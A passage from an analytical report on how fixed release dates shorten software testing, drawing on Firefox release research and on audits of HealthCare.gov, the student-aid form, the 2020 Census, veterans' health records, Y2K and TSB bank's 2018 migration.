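Mozilla's testers ran more tests per day but tested a much smaller part of each version. They kept a fixed set of regression tests for areas that often broke, such as the Flash plug-in, and added tests for recent faults and risky new features. They spent less time checking that old features still worked. The engineer considered the narrower scope the new system's greatest strength because the team could examine a few areas in depth.

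Some tests were missing from the database, which contained mainly manual tests, because Mozilla automated many routine checks during the switch. The engineer said it was impossible to know how much the automated tests covered. Older versions also stayed in use longer, giving people more time to run different tests on them. When Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the length of each release and for gradual changes in the project, rapid releases still had fewer testers and fewer different tests per day, but the increase in test runs disappeared.

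Most of the testers Mozilla lost were volunteers. It kept its core test team about the same size and nearly doubled its number of contractors, whom it could bring in faster than permanent staff. But a few dozen professionals have less varied computers and habits than thousands of volunteers. The engineer said Mozilla often heard about problems only after release, "turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

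Even so, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, found no significant difference in bugs reported after release between Firefox versions from 2010 and 2011, once they allowed for the time between versions. Daily crash counts didn't differ significantly either, but when the newer versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user had started them. Khomh and colleagues couldn't tell whether weaker quality assurance or a few unlucky bugs had caused this. They had only two major versions from before the change to compare with five after it, and they counted only bugs linked to crashes.

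Developers fixed bugs faster under rapid releases, but they fixed a smaller share of them, and the fixes took longer to reach users. Da Costa, Kuleza and Hassan (2017) found that a fixed issue took a median of 57 days longer to reach a rapid release than a traditional one, an increase of 54%. This may be partly because a fix made in the nightly channel normally has to pass through aurora and beta before release.

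In their 2017 review, Kuutila and colleagues suggest that "softer" deadlines, which allow a feature to wait for the next release, may reduce or remove the effects of time pressure. Firefox is consistent with this, as are two operating systems that Mäntylä and colleagues found in the literature, Linux and FreeBSD. Linux came out about every three months and FreeBSD about every twelve, but neither project set deadlines for individual tasks. Reviewers rejected poor work before it entered the shared code. The approach suits a browser or an operating system better than a permit system, which can't open without its payment feature.

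Frequent releases also create work for customers. Some corporate customers had to check thousands of internal programs against each major version of Firefox, and one called the new release schedule "a kick in the stomach". Mozilla responded with an edition for organisations, which it supported for 54 weeks.

Some tests take too long for a short cycle, however well a team organises itself. Petersen and colleagues found that test cycles in rapid releases were often too short for extensive tests of qualities such as performance. A contractor for the US Department of Defense faced external approval tests lasting up to nine months. It partly solved the problem by having them start at the same time as its own tests.

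### Evidence on skipped documents

Researchers have studied how time pressure affects documentation mainly by asking people about it. In a survey by Tang and colleagues, respondents most often cited a lack of time or budget as their reason for not recording why they had made their software design decisions. For example, the designers of the permit system might have had the wardens' devices fetch permits only on Mondays to save battery power. A programmer who didn't know the reason might later switch to hourly updates and drain the batteries by lunchtime.

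Time pressure seems to harm reviews of code and documents in the same way. Ciolkowski and colleagues surveyed 226 people at companies in several countries, and time pressure was the most commonly cited obstacle to reviews, mentioned by 75% of respondents.

In another survey, Nugroho and Chaudron asked why finished code departs from its written design. Here, by contrast, respondents considered meeting a deadline the least important of the reasons offered, and 27% said that deadlines never caused such departures. They put more blame on incomplete or impractical designs.

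These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who dislikes writing documents can easily blame a lack of time and may well believe it. The surveys also deal mostly with design, which comes early. They don't show how many test results, defect lists or user guides were missing on launch day, or how many more would have been ready if the release had been later.

An experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith suggests that asking for written reasons can make hurried people more careful. They used eye-tracking to study people choosing which software to buy. Those under time pressure paid more attention to general features and less to details. But participants who were under pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing searched for information best. Managers who drop written justifications to save time may therefore make less careful decisions.

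### Why the findings seem to clash

Moderate time pressure appears useful in experiments, but people in companies tend to describe it as harmful. Much of this conflict comes from what researchers measure. For example, a team that stops testing early will usually have found more faults per day than one that continues, because faults become harder to find as fewer remain.

In the Goel-Okumoto calculation for the permit system, testers find about 145 faults in 26 days, or 5.6 a day. In 46 days they find 180, or 3.9 a day. Stopping early raises the daily rate by 43%, although nobody works any faster. This effect may explain part of the Aalto students' gain in defects found per hour. It can't explain their strong results on test cases, since they covered just as much in less time.

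Even if the city's testers did work 37% faster under pressure, their 26 days would be worth about 36 normal ones, ten short of the 46 in the plan. They would also have to keep up that pace for more than five weeks. The averages from the Aalto experiment imply that students under pressure spent about 45 minutes on the task and the others a little over an hour. Mäntylä and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about longer periods.

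Longer studies give reason to doubt that people can keep working this way. Fujigaki and Mori measured stress hormones in information-systems engineers. Adrenaline rose before a deadline, but cortisol, their measure of exhaustion, rose after long busy periods. Perlow and colleagues followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students to a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Quick decisions helped it at first, but its managers later ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over good decisions.

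The participants differ too. In the Aalto experiment, 69% of the observations came from students who had never reviewed requirements before, so professionals might do better under pressure. A student with a cash-machine specification can work faster or do less of the task, but a company can also drop a round of regression tests, hire contractors, or leave a document until after the launch. Laboratory experiments don't include such decisions, which probably affect the quality of a release more than how fast each tester works.

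### The effect of the date itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of fixing a release date. The Aalto students were rewarded for speed but had no deadline. Participants in other experiments had a time limit, but none of them had to decide whether to release a product or wait. Researchers who study companies usually measure how tight a schedule was, or how tight people felt it was, so a tight date that managers could move would get the same score as one fixed by statute.

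Comparing projects that had fixed dates with projects that didn't would not show what effect the dates had, because organisations don't fix dates at random. A new benefit system may have a date in law because it is large and politically important, and large projects have more defects anyway. For a fair test, a researcher would have to decide which of many similar projects were released on a set day and which only when they met written conditions, and few organisations would allow that.

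Firefox comes closest to a real test, but Mozilla changed several things at once. It fixed the release dates, shortened the interval between them, let unfinished features wait for a later release, automated tests and hired contractors. Any of these could have affected the number of bugs, and some probably had opposite effects. Van Oorschot and colleagues changed only the due date in a simulation of a real project that had suffered from schedule pressure. With a later date, the simulated project needed less effort overall. That result depends on their assumption that pressure causes errors and extra work, which a real test would have to establish, among other things.

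The evidence is also getting old. The Firefox data end in 2012, and none of these studies examined code written by AI. If programmers can now produce more code in a week, testers may have more to check in the same amount of time, and the problem would then be worse than the older figures suggest.

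## Audits of United States government systems

Government auditors can study how officials behave when a launch date arrives and the system isn't ready, which the experiments left out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually starts an audit because a congressional committee requests one or a law requires it. Large federal departments also have an inspector general, an internal auditor who reports to both Congress and the head of the department.

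### What auditors can and can't see

GAO's staff interviewed officials and read the student-aid system's test plans, test cases and defect data, the contractor's weekly progress reports, and the papers that senior managers saw before approving each stage. Cruz Cain (2024), in *Department of Education*, told Congress how the project compared with the student-aid office's own rules and with industry standards for testing.

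Some of what officials told the auditors was hard to check. For example, they said they had dealt with nine serious defects in the last week before launch, but nearly nine months later GAO had not yet verified this. The department's reports to the White House budget office did not help, because they showed the project as finished in September 2023, three months before the actual launch, with no delay or extra cost.

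Officials and auditors also have reasons to prefer different explanations. An official who skipped tests can blame a date that Congress chose. GAO compares what an agency did with what the rules required, so it will tend to find broken rules. Its recommendations go mostly to the agency, which can follow its own testing policy even though it can't change a date set by law. Auditors who blame management for a failure may therefore understate the effect of the date.

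GAO's choice of projects is a bigger problem, because a project that cut its tests and worked anyway is unlikely to attract its attention. For its 2025 review of federal computing, GAO gave priority to earlier reports that covered several agencies, had important recommendations still open, or had drawn interest from Congress. Those priorities are sensible for an auditor with limited staff.

Auditors who study only failed projects cannot calculate how much cutting tests raises the risk of failure. In a hypothetical group of 200 projects with fixed release dates, half cut their tests. Fifteen of the 100 that cut tests fail badly enough for Congress to notice, as do five of the 100 that ran every test, so the cuts tripled the risk from 5% to 15%. Auditors who study only the 20 failures would find that 75% of them had cut tests, but could not tell from those cases that 85% of the projects that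 cut tests avoided such a failure.

Audits are therefore good evidence of how a release date shortened testing in a particular project, but not of how often this happens.

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required every state to have a marketplace, where people could compare and buy health insurance, by 1 January 2014. The health department set enrolment to begin earlier, on 1 October 2013, to give people time to compare plans and insurers time to process their choices. It proposed the date in July 2011, wrote it into the main contracts that September, and made it a regulation in March 2012.

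At that point the department didn't know how large a system it needed, because states had until December 2012 to apply to run their own marketplaces instead of leaving the job to the federal government. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, had ordered the software without knowing how many states or people it would serve. The requirements kept changing, and by February 2014 the cost of the central marketplace system had risen from $56 million to more than $209 million.

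CMS moved its review of this system's readiness from March 2013 to September, a few weeks before launch. A March review would have left managers six months to fix any problems it found, but by September they could do little except launch or postpone. Contractors later told a House committee that end-to-end testing had begun only about two weeks before the site opened, and that they would have preferred to have months for it.

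CMS also lacked some of the documents that might have exposed the project's problems sooner. It never wrote the acquisition strategy that the department's rules required, which should have listed the project's risks and how officials would address them. It had quality assurance plans but did not use them to monitor the contractors.

Officials knew by then that the project was in difficulty. CMS had complained to the main contractor in writing in April 2013. In August officials considered withholding the contractor's fees but decided against it, and in September CMS moved some of its own staff into the contractor's offices. The Daily Herald quoted GAO's account that officials could either stop work to hold the contractor to account or put all their effort into meeting the October deadline, and they chose the deadline. CMS eventually refused to pay about $267,000, or 2% of the contractor's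 fees.

CMS launched the site without the required approvals and without verifying that it met its performance requirements. On 1 October, many visitors got error messages or slow pages, or couldn't get in at all. In January 2014, CMS gave another company a $91 million contract to continue the work. By June its cost had passed $175 million, partly because CMS had asked for new features. Important parts of the system were still unavailable at that point.

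GAO had warned in June 2013 that the project might run into difficulties. The department replied that it was confident every marketplace would be open and working on 1 October.

In a case study published in 2016, the department's inspector general concluded that the most serious failing was a lack of clear leadership. Nobody had a full view of the project, so managers were slow to recognise how bad its problems had become. This convincingly explains why the work was late, but it is less convincing about why CMS launched anyway, since by September its officials were worried enough to be working in the contractor's building.

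The department's own regulation set a date three months before the one in the act, and the department could have amended it. A later date would have left people less time to choose a plan before coverage began in January. It would also have meant admitting a delay to a law that the president's opponents were trying to repeal, which may have mattered more.

### The student aid system

Ten years later, officials at the student-aid office said they had reduced testing to meet a deadline. The office had already moved the launch from October to December 2023 and could not delay it much longer, because officials understood that the law required them to open the form by 1 January 2024.

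The contract, signed in March 2022, listed 25 requirements, and the office kept only seven of them for the launch. Students and parents would be able to submit a form, but the system could not yet work out their final eligibility for aid or send the results to colleges.

Cruz Cain describes how the earlier checks were delayed until closer to the launch. The office's rules called for a review of the requirements before programming began, but the office finished this review on 6 December 2023, more than a year after programming had started and 24 days before the launch. The reviewers found sections still marked "TBD" and a requirement that used "efficient" without defining it. The contractor's test plan was still a draft when testing began.

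Senior managers reviewed 48 indicators of readiness before acceptance testing and approved the start of testing even though 26 were incomplete. The office hadn't finished the test cases, assigned the testers or scheduled the tests. Officials explained that they had a limited number of weeks before the deadline and could test only what the contractor had delivered.

The office had also hired an independent company to test the system, but the developer delivered the code late, so the company couldn't test everything. The untested parts included the connection to the service that fetches applicants' tax data and calculates how much support they need. The company also wasn't fully independent, since it was working for the developer as a subcontractor. The papers for the final go/no-go decision didn't discuss the company's test results.

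Tests of the whole system had found 29 defects, and 17 were still open around 23 December. Managers approved the launch for 30 December after officials reported that the nine serious defects were fixed. By 6 March 2024 the office had identified another 55 defects, and seven of those still open were in the most severe category. Officials told GAO that they hadn't found these defects earlier because they had reduced the planned tests. They had accepted the risk because the application season was already late and the statutory deadline was close.

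Applicants born in 2000 couldn't get past one section of the 2024–25 Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The system wrongly told graduate students that they qualified for undergraduate grants. It also overestimated how much aid some families could get because it left out their assets. Data and processing errors found in the spring affected about 30% of forms. Colleges had expected eligibility information by the end of January but didn't begin to receive it until March. In a later audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted that the call centre failed to answer 4.0 million of 5.4 million calls during the first five months.

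The following year's form makes a useful comparison, because the same office released it with the same contractor and much more testing by users.

| | Form for 2024–25 | Form for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with real applicants before full release | None of the whole system | Four rounds, with 122,340 forms submitted by the end |
| Test cases that auditors examined | 244 | 108 |
| Test cases with no link to a requirement | 244 (100%) | 95 (88%) |
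| Test cases with no recorded result | 186 (76%) | 59 (55%) |
| Problems reported at launch | Widespread | Few |

The first of the four test rounds produced about 680 forms and the third about 10,000, so the office could fix faults while they affected few people. It recruited applicants with unusual circumstances, such as students in prison and students whose families had mixed immigration status. It also asked colleges to load the results into their own software, which provided the end-to-end testing that had been missing in 2023.

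The comparison is imperfect because the office had also brought in technical leaders in the summer of 2024 and rewritten the contract, and most of the system already existed. Even so, the second launch is good evidence that trials with users could have found many of the faults that applicants encountered in the first.

The release date is harder to blame for the missing records, because testers also kept poor records in the second year, when the office had delayed the form's full release to allow time for trials. GAO attributes the poor records partly to the office's testing standards, which didn't specify what a test case should contain. On another project, the office also couldn't produce 22 of the 32 test reports that the inspector general asked to see.

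The office disputed GAO's emphasis on documents. It said the audit taught "the wrong lessons" by judging a modern project on its compliance with a contract signed years earlier. Officials preferred to release software throughout the year and to choose features by their value to users. They intended to hold trials for every major release but not to write trial plans, because they wanted to spend their limited time on a working form.

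The second launch gives the office's argument some support, because applicants had few problems with a system whose traceability record was almost as bad as before. But officials also need the records. By May 2025 they couldn't tell GAO which of nine outstanding contract requirements the contractor had delivered, because they had stopped tracking them. The contract at that point could cost about $237 million over its full term. Nearly half of the department's staff were also due to lose their jobs that year, and they would take with them any knowledge they hadn't documented.

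### The 2020 Census

Federal law gave the Census Bureau until 31 December 2020 to deliver the population totals that determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The pandemic delayed the count. In April the bureau asked Congress for about four more months, but Congress did not grant the extension. In August the bureau produced a shorter schedule that would still meet the deadline.

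FedScoop's *Fast-tracked census IT systems receive more scrutiny from GAO* reports that the Census Bureau brought forward the end of testing from January to October for the systems that would process the results. The bureau also cut the processing time from 153 days to 77. GAO warned that these changes made defects in the systems more likely, and that the bureau might not have time to deal with them.

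To save the 76 days, the bureau stopped updating its master list of addresses before it had finished collecting data. It gave its subject specialists less time to review the figures. It also worked on the state totals first and postponed the more detailed data that states use to draw electoral districts. The bureau was deciding which checks mattered most, much like the test manager in the parking-permit example, who kept the integration tests and dropped the trial with residents.

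In an October survey, fewer than a quarter of the managers of local census offices were satisfied with the software that assigned addresses to interviewers and planned their routes. They complained that it was slow and inefficient. Bureau officials thought it had performed well, because interviewers completed more cases per hour, and suggested that some managers hadn't understood how it worked. The software could have raised average productivity and still been frustrating to use.

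The Census Bureau had already taken the 2020 census, so its go/no-go decision was whether to deliver the totals on 31 December. During processing, its staff found anomalies in the data that needed more work, and the bureau missed the deadline. It delivered the totals on 26 April 2021, 116 days late and a few days before the end of the extension it had originally requested.

The statutory date was therefore less binding than it looked. The bureau spent months planning to halve its processing time, but took the extra time anyway when it found errors. It could do this partly because no users were waiting to log in on 1 January. The student-aid office had millions of applicants who needed a form, so missing its deadline would have caused immediate, visible harm.

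### The veterans' health record system

The Department of Veterans Affairs set its own dates and moved them several times. In 2018 it signed a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Cerner to replace the medical records software in its hospitals and clinics. It planned to start in Spokane and Seattle in March and April 2020.

In February 2020 the department postponed the Spokane launch to July, because staff needed a more complete system to train on and engineers hadn't finished connecting the new software to older systems. In March it paused the work so that clinicians could deal with the pandemic. In August it set the launch for 24 October. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2021) lists these changes and describes the tests in the last weeks before launch.

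The department had completed all its planned tests by late September 2020 but hadn't resolved all the problems found. There were 17 open findings of critical severity, meaning they could make the system fail. Another 361 were of high severity, meaning they could also cause a failure but staff had an acceptable workaround. The department's test plan required it to resolve both groups before launch.

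On 22 October, two days before the launch, GAO briefed congressional staff and recommended a delay. It said the department should first close every critical finding, and either close each high-severity finding or postpone it with a workaround that users had approved.

The department launched on the planned day and by its figures had met GAO's conditions. It had closed all 17 critical findings and 306 of the 361 others. Of the remaining 55, users had accepted workarounds for 47, seven concerned features planned for later, and one had a solution ready. The go/no-go decision was close to a model one because it had written conditions, a count of open defects and an outside auditor checking the result.

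During the final repairs, the department closed 323 findings in about four weeks, or roughly a dozen a day. Its plan allowed staff to close a finding only after confirming that the repair worked and had caused no new errors. At that pace, they may not have repeated many earlier tests for each repair, though GAO did not report that they skipped any.

The worst known harm came from the unknown queue, a holding area that wasn't on the list, where the new system put doctors' orders it couldn't match to a destination. The department's inspector general reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care had gone there, and that the department's reviewers had linked the queue to 149 cases of patient harm. Clinicians didn't know they had to check the queue because Cerner hadn't told the department about it before the launch.

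This was a failure of documentation more than of testing time. Another month of testing would have helped only if testers had happened to send an order the system couldn't match and then noticed that it never arrived. The hospital could have learned of the problem from a sentence in the operator guide before the first patient was affected.

The department installed the system at four more sites in 2022. In April 2023 it halted new installations while it dealt with problems at the five sites already using the system. It made an exception for a hospital near Chicago that it runs jointly with the military, where the system started in March 2024. In December 2024 the department announced that installations would resume in 2026 at four sites in Michigan, and it later expanded the 2026 plan to 13 sites. It could pause because it was replacing the old software one hospital at a time, whereas HealthCare.gov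 opened on the same day in every state that relied on it.

### The year 2000 date change

The year 2000 programme is the most important exception among the government cases because it had a completely fixed date and a good result. GAO's 1997 guide for federal agencies divided the work into five phases: raising awareness, finding the affected systems, repairing them, testing the repairs, and putting the repaired systems into service. GAO warned that testing might take more than a year and use more than half of the programme's resources. This was a planning estimate, not a measurement of the hours agencies eventually spent, but it is close to the half of the schedule that Brooks recommended for testing.

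The White House budget office then gave every agency the same intermediate dates. Agencies had to finish repairs by September 1998, finish testing by January 1999, and have repaired systems in service by March 1999, nine months before the deadline. By the end of March, 92% of the government's most important systems had met the March date.

The reserve mattered because some work ran late. The US military was still running end-to-end tests in July 1999 but had some months left to finish them. An agency that had planned to finish in December 1999 and fallen equally far behind would have been testing well into 2000.

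Planners had several advantages that the health department lacked. They had known for years that each system had to keep working when the date changed, and that requirement stayed the same. Testers could set a computer's clock forward and compare the results with ones they knew were right. Managers could repair the most important systems first. Agencies had to report their progress to the White House every quarter, so a delay in one phase became visible before it affected the next.

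Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but people still disagree about how much credit the work deserves. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which started late and spent far less, also had few serious failures. This suggests that the danger was smaller than many people believed and that a shorter programme might have been enough.

There are good replies to this. Much of the world used the same American software, so a country could benefit from repairs it hadn't paid for. Countries that relied less on computers had less to repair. Before 2000, testers found many real date faults that would not have disappeared by themselves. Nobody knows how many of them would have caused serious trouble.

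No agency left half of its important systems untested for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much the repairs and the tests each contributed to the outcome, or whether the risk was exaggerated. The schedule is better evidence than the outcome of how fixed dates affect testing, because the earlier deadlines kept months free for it.

### Defence programmes and GAO's testing advice

For *Information Technology* (2020), GAO reviewed 15 computing programmes at the Department of Defense because a law required yearly assessments. It started with the department's list of 29 major programmes and kept those that had an official baseline for cost and schedule and weren't yet fully in service. This is a fairer sample than a set of public failures, but it leaves out programmes that had already finished, probably including some of the quick ones. GAO also warned that the results don't apply to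 the department's other programmes.

Ten of the 15 programmes were between one month and five years behind their original schedules. Officials cited security and performance problems among the reasons for delays of more than a year. Estimated costs had fallen in 11 programmes and risen in four, and officials gave testing delays as one reason for the increases.

Most of these programmes postponed their planned dates, though that doesn't show that testers got all the time they needed. A planned date becomes fixed only when the people in charge are unwilling to accept the consequences of missing it. A military system with no public opening day can be a year late without preventing the public from using a website.

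Eight of the 15 programmes said they had assessed their systems for security weaknesses. These eight had fewer delays and cost increases than the other seven. Early checks may have prevented later problems, but well-run programmes are also more likely to do such checks, and 15 programmes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

GAO has since used its experience of military projects to give general advice on testing. According to its *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), planners of a typical weapons programme fix the cost, schedule and performance early and then work through the stages in order. Major programmes are now expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even a first version. GAO contrasts this with leading companies, which design, test and revise a product in repeated cycles.

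GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) applies this to testers. It recommends that they help plan a programme from the start and test in cycles while engineers are still changing the design, and that users give feedback throughout. It also recommends detailed digital models that testers can use before the real system exists. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases already contained some of this advice, but the policies that govern most weapons spending largely did not.

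The same report argues that late testing often gets blamed for problems that began much earlier. It compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". A programme starts with optimistic assumptions about how well the system will do in tests, and when the tests show they were wrong, managers complain that testing has delayed them. On this view, a longer testing window at the end would reveal the problems more thoroughly but not prevent them.

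The advice fits the civilian cases reasonably well. The student-aid office didn't involve its independent testers until the testing stage, so they had no chance to question the requirements or the design. A trial with a few hundred students in mid-2023 might have found the faults that blocked applicants, if enough of the form worked by then. But HealthCare.gov's managers also divided the work into increments, a method new to CMS, and in September they still didn't know whether the site would work.

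The evidence for the advice has its own selection problem. GAO based the advice on companies it considered leaders in product development, which would exclude companies that tested in cycles and failed. Weapons also differ from benefit systems in many ways, including who uses them and what happens if they arrive late.

The Department of Defense fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent the department its draft report, the defence secretary ordered changes intended to deliver weapons faster. They included an adaptable approach to testing, which is broadly consistent with GAO's advice. They also reduced oversight of tests, which could make it easier to ignore testers who warn that a system isn't ready, even if those testers join the project early.

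### How much the date explains

The table leaves out the 15 defence programmes, which had no common deadline.

| System | Who fixed the date | What happened to testing | What happened at the date | How far the date explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | The health department, three months before the date in the law | Readiness review moved from March to September 2013 | National launch with failures, errors and slow pages | A good deal, together with unclear leadership and changing requirements |
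| Student aid | Congress, after the office had missed its own October date | Planned tests reduced, no trial of the whole system with users | Launch with 7 of 25 requirements, then 55 more defects in ten weeks | Most of the lost testing, but little of the poor record-keeping |
| 2020 Census | Congress | Ended in October instead of January, with processing time halved | Bureau delivered the totals 116 days late | Most of the shortened plan, less of the final result |
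| Veterans' health records | The department, which had moved earlier dates | Planned tests finished, most serious findings closed | Launch at one site, with later harm from an undisclosed feature | Little |
| Year 2000 | The calendar | Target for finishing tests nearly a year early | Few serious failures | The date forced early planning, but can't explain the good result by itself |

These are judgements, and they can be tested by asking what the same managers would have done with a few more months. There is a partial answer for the student-aid system, because the office ran another launch with time for trials, and it went well. Its officials also said they had cut tests to meet the deadline. The officials had an interest in blaming Congress, but the dates of the reviews and the state of the test cases are consistent with their account.

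The effect of the release date is less clear for HealthCare.gov. By 1 December 2013 a reinforced team had repaired the site well enough for most users, so two more months of work before launch might have prevented much of the damage. But that team had new leaders, extra engineers and the president's attention, all because the launch had failed in public. The managers in charge in September might have used a two-month extension no better than they had used the previous six months. Poor management explains the number of faults better than the release date does, though the date probably explains why so many people encountered them on the same day.

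The veterans' system is the strongest evidence against blaming release dates for problems after deployment. The department postponed the launch when it wasn't ready, finished its planned tests and started at a single site, but patients still came to harm. The argument for longer testing windows therefore depends on the other cases.

Managers in the other cases could also have done more with the time they had. CMS could have written its acquisition strategy in 2011, and the student-aid office could have reviewed its requirements before programming began, because neither task required working software. Because their release dates were fixed, they could not make up the lost time at the end. The year 2000 planners had assumed from the start that some of the work would be late and had set aside nine months for delays.

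## Audits and inquiries in Canada and Britain

The managers of HealthCare.gov launched the site on the planned day although they already doubted that it would work. Minutes and internal memos can help investigators trace how people reach such a decision. Investigators had many of these records for TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018, TSB's move to a new computer system left many of those customers unable to use their accounts.

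TSB's board hired a law firm, Slaughter and May, to find out what had gone wrong. In a statement released with the firm's report, TSB (2019) said it had shared more than 2.8 million documents. Two regulators also investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees their safety and soundness. Both fined the bank in December 2022 and published their reasons.

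### Planning backwards from the date

After TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, it kept using Lloyds's computer systems under a contract that could run until 2024. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015. It wanted to move TSB to a British version of its own system by the end of 2017, and expected the move to save about £160 million a year. A Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and then run the new system.

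Sabadell announced the 2017 target in November 2015, before TSB's board had settled on the new system. The planners then worked "right to left", starting from the deadline and fitting the work into the time before it. Planning left to right means estimating each task first and using those estimates to set the date. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) quotes a board paper from that winter which called the plan "aspirational" and said detailed left-to-right plans would have to follow. TSB adopted its master plan in March 2016, when the work was already several months late, and set the launch for 5 November 2017.

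Acceptance testing soon fell behind. The first phase was due to end in March 2017, but managers postponed this to April and then to August. Testers often had nothing to test. In March 2017, only 18% of the failures they recorded were genuine user defects, and most of the rest occurred because programmers had not yet finished the function being tested.

In September 2017 TSB's managers told the board they would miss the November date. They described that date as "deliberately very ambitious" and as a "forcing mechanism" that had kept staff and suppliers working quickly. Austin had recommended tight internal targets for much the same reason, but Sabadell had also made this one public. The managers said they wanted to set the next date only once, and with confidence. Nine days after the board asked for a new plan, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The board didn't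 approve the plan until 24 October.

Based on the previous five months, consultants had projected that the full set of acceptance tests would take 33 weeks, until May 2018, and that a reduced set of 38,848 would take 23 weeks, until the end of February. TSB's new plan contained slightly more tests than the reduced set but scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December, with ten groups allowed to run into January. The plan left about ten weeks for testing from the day the board approved it, compared with about 18 in the consultants' shorter projection.

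The plan could work only if SABIS repaired every serious defect in time for retesting by Christmas and the testers found no new business defects. TSB's risk department considered the assumptions reasonable but said it had not had time to examine them in depth. The internal auditors had not checked whether SABIS had enough staff. According to the FCA, the board did not challenge the plan sufficiently. The acceptance tests continued until April 2018, much closer to the consultants' estimate than to the planners'.

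TSB maintained throughout that it would not move until it was ready, and both regulators accept this. In principle, its release date depended on test results, and TSB had already postponed once. But an April launch became harder to postpone. In January 2018 TSB learned that it had to move by June to keep its existing method of calculating its capital needs. In February Sabadell told investors that the move would take place on 21 April. On 10 April the board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice, which ended TSB's right to the alternative, a copy of the Lloyds system run by another company.

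### Tests that ran at the same time

The first plan put the main kinds of test one after another. These are the dates on which each was supposed to end:

| Work | First plan | Plan of October 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | March 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018, with some functions postponed |
| Acceptance tests with real customer data | August 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018 |
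| Separate round of regression tests | None planned | January 2018 | Never held |
| Tests of speed, security and recovery | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests until March 2018 | Ended on 17 April 2018 |
| Launch | 5 November 2017 | 15 March 2018 at the earliest | 22 April 2018 |

TSB postponed the launch by five and a half months, but the acceptance tests finished about a year late. The first plan left seven months between the end of these tests and the launch, but the actual gap was at most three weeks. Postponing a launch doesn't necessarily give testers more time, because the earlier work may be delayed even longer.

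TSB coped by running different kinds of test at once, which can save time but can also waste it. Testers who measure how fast a payment goes through may have to start again if a programmer changes the payment function the next day. At TSB, some of the speed tests failed because the functions they relied on did not exist yet, and repeating them took up more of the remaining weeks. The FCA concedes that some overlap is unavoidable while programmers are still building the system.

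The October plan included 15 guiding principles to limit risk. One called for less work in parallel, another required a clean trial of the data transfer before the full dress rehearsals, and a third required a separate round of regression tests after the acceptance tests. On 18 January 2018 the risk department warned the bank's executives that each of these three would be difficult to follow with an April launch, but the executives kept the date and dropped all three.

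Testers still did some regression testing by repeating some earlier checks during other rounds. But TSB listed the missing round of regression testing among the risks it was accepting, and acknowledged that customers and staff might encounter more new defects after launch than it would otherwise have expected.

### The test that used half the system

Lost weeks played less of a part in the most damaging omission. TSB's new system ran in two data centres, designed to share customers so that either could take over if the other failed. The bank planned to simulate large numbers of people using its website and mobile app across both centres at once.

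The contract with SABIS had included plans for a separate copy of the system for tests like this, but TSB didn't have one. Its internal auditors raised the problem in August 2017, and managers promised to obtain a copy closer to the launch. By January 2018 they had postponed this until after the launch, because the equipment they meant to upgrade was in use for extra trials of the data transfer.

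The testers therefore had to use the real system, which was already running TSB's cash machines, public website and mortgage services. A test across both centres would have taken the cash machines offline for three or four hours. On 28 February the committee responsible for testing decided to run it anyway. SABIS then suggested using just one centre, and TSB's staff agreed informally. They did not record the decision or report it to anyone above them.

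They reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two could handle it easily. This holds for capacity if engineers have set up the centres identically and requests go to the right one. After the launch, a customer could log in at one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the login and so showed a message that the session had expired.

The FCA thinks the full test would probably have exposed this fault. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the problems. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* (2019) reports that TSB accepted that testing both data centres might have revealed them in advance.

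Unlike the developers in Austin's model, TSB's staff seem to have believed that their shortcut was harmless. They saw a purely technical choice between a test and a few hours of cash-machine service, and they thought only the test was risky. Moving the launch to May would not by itself have changed their minds, but it might have given TSB time to build the separate copy and so avoid the choice.

### How warnings were lost before the decision

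Before the go/no-go decision, the head of each of 12 departments had to sign a statement that the department was ready. Each head was originally supposed to confirm that the tests of speed and reliability had met the department's needs. Discussions of these tests were taking so long that in February 2018 the executives agreed that the IT department would confirm which tests had taken place and the other departments would rely on that confirmation. The FCA found no sign that anyone had explicitly told the board about this change.

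The IT department circulated a 65-page document of test results on the afternoon of 17 April, the day before the board met. The document mentioned that the tests had simulated heavy traffic on only one data centre, but presented this as reassuring because the real system would have twice the capacity. A two-page summary followed at 5.19 p.m., and the department heads used it to complete their statements. According to the PRA, the summary did not explicitly mention the single data centre.

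On 8 April, two weeks before the launch, the bank's executives asked the risk department to end its independent oversight of the project. They did not want it to distract people who were very short of time, or to raise new problems that nobody could resolve before the launch. The department agreed to keep making observations but apparently made none. In its final opinion, the department supported the launch and noted "only a few gaps" in its coverage. These included regression tests, tests of speed and reliability, and trials of complete tasks on the real system.

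On 5 April, SABIS confirmed in a letter that it was ready and cited similar confirmations from its most important suppliers. All but one of these documents listed unfinished work, and they partly described what the companies intended or expected to do. TSB's chief information officer, who had previously run the Spanish part of SABIS, told the board that the letter was reliable. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on his conduct found that the letter was not in any of the board's papers and that he had relied on it too heavily. The regulator fined him £81,620. It also noted that he had been instrumental in the 2017 decision to postpone the launch.

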